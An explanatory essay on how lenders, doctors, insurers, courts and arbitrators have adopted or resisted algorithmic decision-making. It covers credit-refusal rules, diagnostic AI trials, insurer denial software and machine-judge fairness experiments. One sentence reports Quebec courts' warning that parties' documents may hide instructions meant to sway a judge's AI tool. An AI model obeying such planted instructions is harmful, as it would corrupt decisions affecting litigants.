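Scoring also depends on more human judgment than the printed card shows. Fair, Isaac paid housewives a few cents per file to turn handwritten payment records into codes, and former coders told Poon how much interpretation this took. Defenders of scoring can reply that the coders and analysts made their choices before anyone applied, so they could not use those choices against an applicant they disliked. That is a real advantage over a loan officer, though a choice made in advance can still disadvantage a whole group.

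### Reasons for refusal

American law has long required lenders to explain refusals, whether a person or a formula made the decision. *Reg B adverse action*, a page on BankersOnline, quotes the rule that the reasons must be specific, so lenders can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency now in charge of Regulation B, describes one way to choose the reasons in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender compares the applicant's points on each question with the average for people who barely passed, and reports the biggest shortfalls.

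The applicant in the example scored ten points below that average for time at her address, seven below for housing and three below for bank accounts, so her letter would list "length of residence" first. The letter doesn't have to say that she had lived there too short a time, or how long would have been enough. The lender must name the real factor even when its relevance is hard to see, as with the commentary's example, "age of automobile". According to CustomsMobile's copy of the federal code, the lender also can't just tick the nearest box on a standard form.

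Brief reasons like these are a poor substitute for a hearing. The applicant cannot explain that she moved to be near a sick parent, unless the lender sends borderline scores to a member of staff, as some do. But the reasons can reveal a mistake, such as a late payment that belongs to someone else. An inspector can also recalculate them from the scorecard, whereas a loan officer who disliked an applicant could think of a respectable reason afterwards.

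This method works because each answer on the card has its own points. In a more complex model, the value of a long residence might depend on income and existing debts, and then there is no single correct way to measure how much each factor contributed to a refusal. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, reports that in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its guidance on refusals by complex algorithms, along with dozens of other documents. The agency said the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The duty to give reasons still applies, because it comes from Regulation B itself. European law can cover the score as well as the lender, since the EU's highest court held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

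### American rules in late 2026

For almost fifty years, Regulation B also included an "effects test", which let applicants challenge a neutral-looking practice that put a protected group at a disadvantage, even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. For example, if the points for time at address shut out many more Black applicants than white ones, the lender would have had to defend them, and a scorecard that predicted repayment just as well with a smaller gap would have undermined its defence.

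The CFPB removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the new wording. A neutral factor now breaks the federal rule only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour a protected group. Because a formula has no intentions, an applicant has to prove what the people who built or chose it intended, which will be difficult if they never looked at race.

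The agency mainly argues that the Act's wording doesn't support the effects test. NCLC replies that Congress took the Act's approach from a Supreme Court employment case that had applied such a test, and left it unchanged through many later amendments. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* counts roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed. Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. Fair-housing campaigners filed one in Washington, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other on 29 October.

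The Fair Housing Act separately protects home loan borrowers. The Supreme Court read it in 2015 as covering discriminatory effects, but the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on them. States can go further, and New Jersey has had its own rule against discriminatory effects since late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block that rule in September 2026. Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*, quotes the association's lawyers, who call the state's regime the most expansive and aggressive in the nation. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, gives their main objection, that the rule pushes lenders to consider race when federal law forbids it.

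The objection has some merit, because a lender can't compare two scorecards for racial effects without data on applicants' race or estimates of it. But the lender could use that information only to choose between the scorecards, then score every applicant without it, as the Federal Reserve's staff did when they tested their model. Until the courts decide, a scorecard that satisfies the federal rule on car loans may still break the law in New Jersey.

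## When a profession controls the tool and answers for errors: medicine

A finance company could order its clerks to use a scorecard, but hospitals have seldom been able to give doctors such an order, because doctors have a large say in which tools they use. Licensing laws let only qualified people diagnose and treat patients, with narrow exceptions. Hospitals buy the tools, usually after consulting the doctors who will use them, and a doctor can still choose not to use one. When treatment goes wrong, the patient sues the doctor and often the hospital, but rarely the company that wrote the software.

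Doctors' best argument for keeping the decision is that they are the ones who get sued. In an American malpractice case, the patient usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done. If a program recommends an unusual treatment, a doctor who follows it and harms the patient has to justify departing from normal practice, while a doctor who ignores it has a defence even if the program was right. Ignoring a tool is therefore legally safer as long as few colleagues use it.

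Nobody is sure how courts will divide the blame either. One of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees said clinicians worry about whether it will fall on the AI, its programmer, the company, the health system that bought the AI, or the doctor "at the end of the whole process".

### Two programs that did well and went unused

In the early 1970s Tim de Dombal, a surgeon in Leeds, built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. It used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities using evidence. Suppose that a quarter of such patients have appendicitis and half have harmless pain that will clear up by itself, so the odds of appendicitis against harmless pain are 1 to 2. If the pain has moved to the lower right in 60% of appendicitis cases but only 10% of harmless ones, that symptom is six times as common in appendicitis, and the odds for a patient who has it become 3 to 1. The program repeated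 this for each symptom and several diseases, using the records of earlier patients.

*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal et al., 1972) compared a computer program's diagnoses with doctors' for 304 patients. The program was correct for 91.8% of them, and the most senior doctor to see each patient was correct for 79.6%. In a larger 1986 study of 16,737 patients, the accuracy of doctors' first diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3% after eight hospitals introduced the program, and the share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had burst fell by half. The study had no control group, and the doctors had also started using standard forms and getting feedback on their results, so some of the improvement may not have come from the program.

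MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the same decade, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It used several hundred rules taken from specialists, each with a number showing how strongly its evidence supported its conclusion. If one rule supported a particular bacterium at 0.6 and another at 0.4, MYCIN used the second to reduce the remaining uncertainty, giving 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. In a 1979 evaluation, eight outside specialists judged prescriptions for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had written them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members.

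The Leeds program never became a normal part of emergency care, and MYCIN never entered routine use. A doctor using MYCIN could ask why it requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it displayed the rules involved. Its history therefore doesn't fit the common explanation that doctors won't follow a machine that can't explain its conclusions. Physicians did value explanations, though. When Teach and Shortliffe surveyed them for a 1981 paper, they ranked explanation as the most important feature of such a system, well above never making a mistake.

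Fear of lawsuits is a better explanation, but not a sufficient one. Software that interprets electrocardiograms raised the same questions about liability, yet it spread through hospitals in the 1970s and 1980s. It printed its reading on the trace, and the doctor checked it with no extra work. MYCIN required a doctor to type answers at a terminal for half an hour or so, which alone could have kept a busy ward from using it.

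In breast X-ray screening, by contrast, a tool spread despite performing badly. In 1998 American regulators approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, soon paid extra for its use, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) then compared about 626,000 mammograms and found no benefit. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. The software took little of their time, brought in money and left the decision with them, and these advantages mattered more to its adoption than whether it worked.

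### The Swedish screening trial

Newer software for the same job does work, and Sweden tested it in a randomised trial before expanding its use. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reports on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to that standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI scored each examination for risk, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader.

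With AI, radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and they found more cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without. False positives, where a woman returns for further tests and turns out not to have cancer, stayed at about 1.5%.

Detecting more cancers is not always better, because some tumours would never have caused trouble. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found between a normal screening result and the next appointment. There were 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a press text carried by ecancer, calls this a 12% reduction. The confidence interval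 runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the researchers had set out to show only that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and the 18% upper limit just meets that test.

Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers at screening, compared with 262 in the other group, yet only 11 fewer turned up in the following two years. Most of the 76 extra cancers would therefore have stayed hidden for at least that long. Some would probably have appeared at the next screening, larger and harder to treat, and others might never have mattered. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Early detection finds tumours like these, but harmless tumours can look much the same. The trial's sensitivity figures, 80.5% of cancers caught with AI against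 73.8% without, don't resolve the question because they count every tumour found at screening as a success. Later screening rounds with the same women should resolve it.

Adoption went ahead without those rounds. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun using the method, and quotes the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, as saying that this mostly means adding software to existing IT systems. Large non-randomised studies elsewhere had also found similar gains. In a German study of some 463,000 women, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

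Radiologists had good reasons to welcome AI in breast screening. They are in short supply, and the AI took over work that many clinics struggled to staff, while a radiologist still read every mammogram and signed every result. Gommers told ecancer that the trial did not support replacing professionals. The case is weaker evidence of acceptance by patients. Lund University notes that the examination feels no different to the woman having it because the AI is used afterwards, and women who never noticed a change have not accepted it in any strong sense.

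### Diagnosis without a doctor

In April 2018 the American regulator, the FDA, authorised IDx-DR (since renamed LumineticsCore), a system that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor having to interpret them. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't treated in time. A nurse or assistant in an ordinary clinic takes the photographs, and the software's output is either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to come back in a year.

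The trial that led to authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The system caught 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. About 24% of participants had more than mild disease. At these rates, the system would send about 280 of 1,000 similar patients to a specialist, about 70 of them unnecessarily, and would miss about 30 who needed referral.

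The company behind it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance, so the clinic doctor is not liable for an image they never read. The American Medical Association took the same position in 2019, saying that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis. This addresses the objection about malpractice that one of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees raised. Accepting liability is also a commercial choice, since a firm that knows its error rate can insure against errors.

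Even so, the system has spread slowly. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for AI eye screening between January 2018 and June 2023, in a country with some 38 million people with diabetes. Claims miss clinics that pay in other ways, but not enough of them to change this conclusion. Taking liability off the doctor removed one obstacle, but a clinic still has to buy a special camera, train someone to use it and fit the test into a short visit, for a modest fee. Insurers had no dedicated billing code for it until 2021.

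Scotland got further with less trouble. Its national eye-screening programme has used software since about 2011 to pick out photographs with no sign of disease, so staff need to grade only the rest. A single public body runs the programme, and it already had the cameras and employed the people whose work the software reduced.

### What 83% against 36% leaves out

Machines now do far better than many doctors at a much harder task, diagnosing very difficult cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of such cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with access to reference materials got 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

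*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, turned 304 published cases into simulated encounters for such a contest. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests, and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file releases a finding only when asked for it. If the published case does not mention a test, the model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and marks it correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

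MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks tests, and the other three look for contrary evidence, object to expensive tests and check the work. How much this helps depends on the underlying model. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that the arrangement raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 72% to almost 87% on the hard cases, but that on emergency cases the model scored about 85% with or without it. General-purpose models that any hospital could license therefore already outperform these physicians on the emergency cases too.

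The comparison favors the AI in some ways. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the physicians were not working as a team of specialists, as they would on a case this difficult. The gatekeeper answers every question clearly, while real patients forget things or leave them out. Every published case has a diagnosis, so the hard set can't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone who is just tired. These differences are unlikely to explain a 47-point gap, but it's unclear how much of it would remain in a clinic.

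Other studies have used real patients or their records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that in April 2026 researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston found that an OpenAI model matched and often beat doctors, including on the records of patients already treated in the hospital's emergency department. In October Google published a study in which its chatbot, AMIE, took medical histories from 98 people before primary care visits while doctors watched every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, that they corrected or added to as many as six, and that the study had no comparison group. Microsoft plans a larger trial at Beth Israel, in which patients will get their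 usual care and those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its advice with the doctors'.

Good results there would not be enough to put the system in charge of a diagnosis. A patient can't sue MAI-DxO, no licensing board can discipline it, and no insurer has a standard fee for what it does. MYCIN was in a similar position in 1979. It had scored higher than the specialists, but hospitals did not use it routinely. But doctors can now consult a language model in seconds. Some of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees liked chatbots because they could question them as they would a colleague, whereas older tools gave one answer and took no follow-up questions. So these systems will probably spread first as second opinions, which leave professional control intact.

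That may not last where doctors are scarce and the decision is routine. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Doctronic renews some common prescriptions without a doctor, after physicians review an initial batch. Doctronic bought malpractice insurance covering the AI, much as the makers of IDx-DR had done.

### Algorithms that refuse care

Insurers also use software to judge patients' medical needs, and the reaction has been hostile. In 2023 ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna, a large American insurer, that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the company would pay for. When they did not match, company doctors signed the refusals, often in batches. Over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software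 that sped up payment, and that most of the refusals came after patients had been treated.

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a class action over nH Predict, a program that compares an older patient with similar past patients to estimate how long they will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The families who sued in 2023 say the company stopped paying when the estimated stay ended, whatever the patient's doctors advised. UnitedHealth says the tool guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead.

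The plaintiffs claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, based on how often patients win their appeals. Like the share of baseball calls overturned on challenge, that figure covers only the cases that someone contested. KFF, a health research organisation, found that private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the plans reversed 81.7% of those. The true error rate is unknown, but the other 88% of refusals stood, and it would be surprising if they were all correct.

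State legislatures responded quickly. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer can still use an algorithm, but the algorithm must take account of the patient's own history and may not rely only on group data. This is close to what patients in the experiments said they wanted. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on the same subject in 2025.

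The difference in reception is hard to explain by the technology. Cigna's system was little more than a list, and nH Predict appears to be an ordinary actuarial tool, while the software that radiologists welcomed is far more opaque. California's law also lets a program approve a treatment on its own but requires a doctor when the same program would deny it.

That suggests the direction of the errors is what matters. A doctor reviews a detection program's false alarms and usually corrects them, but when an insurer's program wrongly refuses coverage, treatment stops unless the patient appeals. Detection programs also miss disease, though. The Swedish AI withheld a second radiologist from most women in its group, and IDx-DR tells some people with eye disease to come back in a year, yet neither has met much protest. The patients these programs miss don't know that anything has gone wrong, whereas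 patients refused by an insurer get a letter.

Whose interest the machine serves better explains why people accept or reject it. An insurer keeps the money when it refuses a claim. A Swedish region also saves money when one radiologist does the work of two, but it ran a trial to find out what women might lose by it and published the results. Insurers have not published comparable evidence that the patients they refuse do just as well. Organ transplants also use a formula to decide who is refused care. Since 2002 American hospitals have ranked adults waiting for a liver largely by a score calculated from blood tests, and each liver given to one patient is refused to the rest. The body that runs the list earns nothing by passing someone over, and doctors and patients broadly accept ranking by formula, though they argue about the formula and have had it revised.

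Self-interest alone doesn't provoke people, though. Radiologists earned extra fees from detection software that did not help, but patients hardly complained, since they got more attention and someone else paid. With the insurers' programs, the decider profits and the patient immediately notices a loss. A human employee in the same job has the same incentive, which fits Bosri and colleagues' finding that people rated the person and the machine almost equally in an insurance scenario.

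If so, requiring a clinician's decision addresses only part of the complaint. A doctor has a licence to lose and can notice something the program missed, but this doctor works for the insurer. Cigna's refusals already carried a doctor's signature, and critics call such arrangements human-washing, meaning that a nominal reviewer makes a machine's decision look legitimate. Medicare has met the same objection. In 2025 it announced a programme for six states in which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. A clinician must make any refusal, but the companies receive a share of the money saved by refusals.

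## When people expect a hearing and reasons: courts and arbitration

Judges, like doctors, have a large say in which tools they use. But people who go to court expect a hearing and reasons, which patients can often do without. A patient has few grounds for complaint if the doctor says little but gets the diagnosis right, whereas someone who loses a court case usually wants to have put their side to whoever decided it and to know why it failed.

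### Procedural justice

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a judge or official reaches a decision, as distinct from its outcome. John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, studied it in experiments in the 1970s. In one, students ran rival companies in a business game, and some then stood trial for spying on the other side. Whether they won or lost, the accused rated a trial as fairer when each side had its own advocate than when a single investigator gathered the evidence for the judge. Thibaut and Walker argued that people want control over what the judge hears because it gives them some influence over the result.

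Other psychologists, notably Tom Tyler, found that people value a hearing for more than the influence it gives them. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students had to meet a work target. Some gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only after hearing what it was, and some had no say. Students who spoke too late to change anything still rated the procedure as fairer than students with no say did. Tyler's explanation is that a chance to speak shows people that they count as members of the community.

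Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, review this research before reporting new experiments. They note that speaking helps only if people feel heard, and that a chance to speak can backfire when it plainly makes no difference. Reasons matter most to the loser, and specific reasons satisfy people better than vague ones, an assumption behind the American requirement that lenders explain refusals. Litigants who think the procedure was fair are also more likely to recognise the court's authority and accept its ruling, so procedural justice is one source of legitimacy.

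### The case against machine judges

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that the defining feature of a court is how litigants take part. People take part in an election by voting and in a contract by bargaining, while a litigant takes part by "presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in his favor". Fuller thought that anything that made this participation pointless would destroy adjudication itself.

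Nothing in that definition mentions human beings, so the case against machine judges needs further premises:

1. A litigant's arguments have a point only if the judge can respond to reasons, so that a good argument can change the result because it is good.
2. A machine calculates an output and does not respond to reasons.
3. Someone who argues before a machine therefore does not really take part, and what the machine does is not adjudication.
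4. People sense this, so they will see machine courts as unfair and be less willing to obey them.

The premise that machines cannot respond to reasons has held up least well over time. Chen and colleagues could still cite a 2017 experiment in which adding ungrammatical distractions to a passage cut some programs' reading accuracy from over 75% to 7%. A program that easily distracted is not following an argument. Today's language models can answer a legal argument point by point and change their conclusion when shown a clause they had overlooked.

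A litigant mainly needs the result to depend on the merits of the arguments, even if a critic is right that the machine only imitates understanding. Researchers can test that dependence without deciding what a machine understands. They can remove a good argument and see whether the result changes, then add an irrelevant one and see whether it stays the same. A machine might well fail the second half of that test by responding to something other than reasons. Quebec's courts, in *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), warn judges that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions that sway an AI tool.

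The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks that law shows people respect by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. On this account, a machine might get every case right and still show no respect to anyone, so no test of its performance can answer the argument.

The law professor Eugene Volokh replied to such objections in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He thinks critics compare the machine with an ideal judge, when the right question is "only whether they are at least as fair as human judges". Human judges get tired, skim files and have prejudices. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan adds that nobody can reliably test a judge by presenting the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a Black one. Anyone with access to a machine can run that test as often as they like.

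Volokh's comparison works well for qualities that both humans and machines can have to some degree, such as accuracy, impartiality and thoroughness. It does not address Waldron's point, because if only a person can show respect, improving a machine will not make it show any. The premise that people will see machine courts as unfair, however, is a factual claim, which Chen and colleagues tested.

### John Smith before a human and an algorithm

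In September 2020, the researchers recruited 1,710 people to match the American population in age, gender, race and politics. Each read one story about a man called John Smith, who lost in every version. In one, he had bought a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, and an arbitrator refused him a refund. In another, the police had found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and the court refused him bail. In the third, he had robbed a bank and a teller had died of a heart attack, and he received the maximum sentence of 15 years for manslaughter.

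The researchers also randomly varied three things. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, and the story described both as highly accurate or competent. John either had a hearing or did not. At the algorithm's hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. The decision was either interpretable, meaning anyone could trace on a flowchart how much each factor had counted, or too complex to explain simply.

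Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.466 points lower than the human. Chen and colleagues call this difference the human-AI fairness gap. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 points and an interpretable decision by 0.305. The table gives average ratings by story, calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Story | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
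|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Bail | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Prison sentence | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

Chen and colleagues found no evidence that the gap grew when more was at stake or when the decision called for moral judgment. The gap looks larger for sentencing, but the samples were too small to distinguish a difference of that size from chance. The overall gap is fairly modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is half the size of the preference for humans that Qin and colleagues found in tasks where people doubt AI's ability or want personal treatment.

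In March 2021, the team repeated the bail story with 5,086 people to see whether a hearing or an interpretable decision helped a human judge more than an algorithm. The gap between the human judge and the algorithm was 0.578 points this time, and the benefits of a hearing (0.287) and an interpretable decision (0.295) were almost the same as before.

### Can a machine give a hearing?

In the larger study, a hearing made the algorithm seem fairer by about 0.23 points, compared with 0.36 for the human judge. The difference could be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the hearing helped both about equally. That may slightly understate the human advantage. In the first study, the hearing also helped the human judge more, and pooling the two studies gives a difference of about 0.17 points, at the edge of statistical significance. People seem to value a hearing before a machine,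 though perhaps less than one before a person.

The team also asked participants how accurate and thorough they thought the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had a good opportunity to make his case. The team estimated how much of the fairness gap each belief explained. Accuracy would explain all of it, for example, if people who thought the human and the algorithm equally accurate also thought them equally fair. The team attributed 29.3% of the gap to accuracy, 27.3% to thoroughness, 12.0% to understanding John's perspective and only 2.0% to his opportunity to make his case.

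These figures suggest that people rate machine judges as less fair mostly because they think machines do the job worse, which a better machine could fix. But the figures depend on strong statistical assumptions. Participants also rated fairness before they answered the other questions, so someone who disliked machine judges could have lowered the accuracy score to match. Participants had just read that the algorithm was highly accurate, and many evidently didn't believe it. Evidence might persuade them where a court can check the algorithm's answers, but not on prison sentences, because there is no correct answer to check them against.

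Chen and colleagues propose "algorithmic offsetting", which means making up for the machine's disadvantage by giving it a better procedure. An algorithm that gave a hearing and an interpretable decision scored about as well as a human judge who gave neither. When the human judge also gave both, the gap was about 0.7 points. Offsetting is therefore more useful where people now get a decision on paper from an official they never meet than in a criminal court, where the defendant already gets a hearing.

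The participants, all American, were also bystanders who had not lost a case themselves. About a fifth could not correctly recall whether John had a hearing, which probably made the hearing's effect look smaller. The participants answered before most people had used a chatbot, when a hearing before a computer was harder to imagine.

Still, the experiments weaken the claim that only a human can make people feel heard, though they can't refute Fuller or Waldron, who were writing about what a hearing is. Fairness ratings could also mislead a court, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A court could add a long hearing that never alters the machine's decision and still get better ratings, much as the students in 1990 felt better for speaking after the target was fixed. Courts could guard against this by checking that a good argument can change the result.

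### What judges allow in 2026

Judges have taken a much firmer line than the public. On 9 October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, under which AI may "support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or use of discretion. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that the judge must review, verify and approve every AI output and remains fully accountable. Judges have piloted AI for tasks such as summarising, transcribing and redacting documents, building chronologies and putting text into plainer language.

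Quebec's four levels of court issued their guidelines on 31 August. The courts explain the ban more fully than the English judges did, and their reasoning is close to Fuller's. They write that judging is an exclusively human act that rests on deliberation, respect for dignity and moral responsibility. They add that AI has no conscience, answers to nobody and works in largely opaque ways.

The Quebec judges also draw a useful distinction between reporting testimony and evaluating it. A judge may use AI to report what a witness said, and in what order, because anyone can check that against the recording, but should not use it to select what is relevant, decisive or credible. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since any summary of a two-day testimony leaves things out, which implies that they matter less. The guidelines' optional checklist partly reflects this problem by asking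 judges whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool.

Quebec's rules are recommendations, and the province's judges have both prohibited uses of AI and experimented with it. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a trial from December 2025 to March 2026 in which 22 volunteers, about 11% of the court's judges, used AI agents in their work. By August, the courts still had no officially approved AI tool.

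India's Supreme Court published draft regulations on AI on 3 June. *Supreme Court releases draft AI rules* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that courts may use AI for scheduling, research, translation and summaries, but not to deliver judgments, pass sentence or decide whether a witness is credible. The draft also bans "black-box" scores of a person's risk and the use of AI to decide who is eligible for bail, according to *Supreme Court AI rules* (Sahdev, 2026). American courts are more permissive about risk scores, which some judges see at sentencing. The Indian rules were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran.

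Sahdev agrees with the judges but asks why a bail hearing should guarantee human attention when a loan application or an insurance claim does not. One answer is that a court can lock someone up, whereas a refused borrower can try another lender. Porter's theory suggests another, that judges have the standing to keep their discretion and loan officers never did. Judges wrote all three sets of rules for themselves, so the rules are good evidence of what the profession will accept but weak evidence about litigants.

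Senior judges also disagree about how long the ban should last. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that AI should never displace the human role in judging (Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). Sir Geoffrey Vos thinks AI will inevitably decide some kinds of case eventually, but he describes three obstacles in *AI in Arbitration* (Vos, 2026), a speech he gave while head of civil justice in England and Wales. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", which he thinks a machine probably can't be, though others disagree. Parliament would have to change the law to remove the right to a human judge. And nobody has yet built and tested models that are reliable enough. Even if these obstacles were overcome, Vos would be reluctant to deprive people of a final human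 decision on their legal rights.

### What Estonia and China have done

Estonia's Ministry of Justice said in 2022 that there had never been a project to build a robot judge for small claims, though Estonia is often cited in this debate as having one. The ministry said it was looking at ways to automate procedural steps in routine matters such as orders to pay an undisputed debt. Chen and colleagues had written that Estonia was piloting AI for small claims, citing a 2019 Wired article about a system for disputes under €7,000.

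China has gone much further than Estonia, but its judges still formally decide cases. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) describes China as arguably the world's most advanced user of AI in adjudication. Its courts have systems that find similar past cases, and judges in Shenzhen use language models to help write decisions. The "AI judge" that the Beijing Internet Court introduced in 2019 was an on-screen figure that answered questions about procedure. In 2022, the Supreme People's Court instructed courts that AI may assist judges but never decide in their place.

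The formal rule is therefore much the same as in England, but its purpose differs. Lim and Akdemir argue that transparency in common-law courts, such as those of England and America, lets the parties contest a decision, while in China it mainly lets supervisors monitor judges. Chinese judges have also embraced AI to standardise rulings, whereas common-law judges tend to see it as a threat to their authority. This fits Porter's account fairly well, since judges who must answer to supervisors have reason to want their rulings to resemble those of other judges. The difference also suggests that the American ratings of a fair hearing may not carry over to a country where people expect something different from a court.

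### An AI that drafts the award

In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private judge of their choosing settle their dispute, and public courts will generally enforce the decision, called an award. Arbitration resembles a civil trial in most ways that matter to Fuller, because each side presents evidence and arguments and usually gets reasons. But an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement, so arbitration is a good case for studying what consent changes.

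The American Arbitration Association, which has administered more than eight million cases since 1926, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. The association and its international division trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts (AAA-ICDR, 2025). It handles only construction disputes between two parties who agree to a decision based only on documents. This excludes any case that depends on whether to believe a witness (Mayer Brown, *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!*, 2025).

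Both parties must opt in; otherwise, the case goes to the usual process. The parties file their documents, and the AI extracts the claims and summarizes each side's position. The parties check and correct the summary before the AI assesses the merits and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

Letting the parties correct the summary is the cleverest part of the design. Losing parties often suspect that the arbitrator never understood their case, and here they can check the AI's understanding before it decides anything, a chance few human judges offer. This step also addresses thoroughness, which accounted for over a quarter of the fairness gap in Chen and colleagues' analysis. But the AI can still summarize a case accurately and then decide badly because it gave a point the wrong weight.

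When AI drafts an arbitration decision, the human arbitrator has the last word but sees the AI's conclusion before reaching their own. Guidelines for judges in Quebec advise against using AI to draft reasons or suggest an outcome, so a judge who followed them could not work this way. Gorer (2026) worries in *AI Arbitration* that arbitrators will drift into approving drafts, and that small disputes will go to machines while large ones still get full human attention.

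The association estimates that the AI arbitrator will cut the time a case takes by 20–25% and its cost by 35–45%, compared with ordinary documents-only arbitration. Its announcements don't include the number of cases decided so far. That omission matters because the service is opt-in, so the share of parties who choose it would measure acceptance directly.

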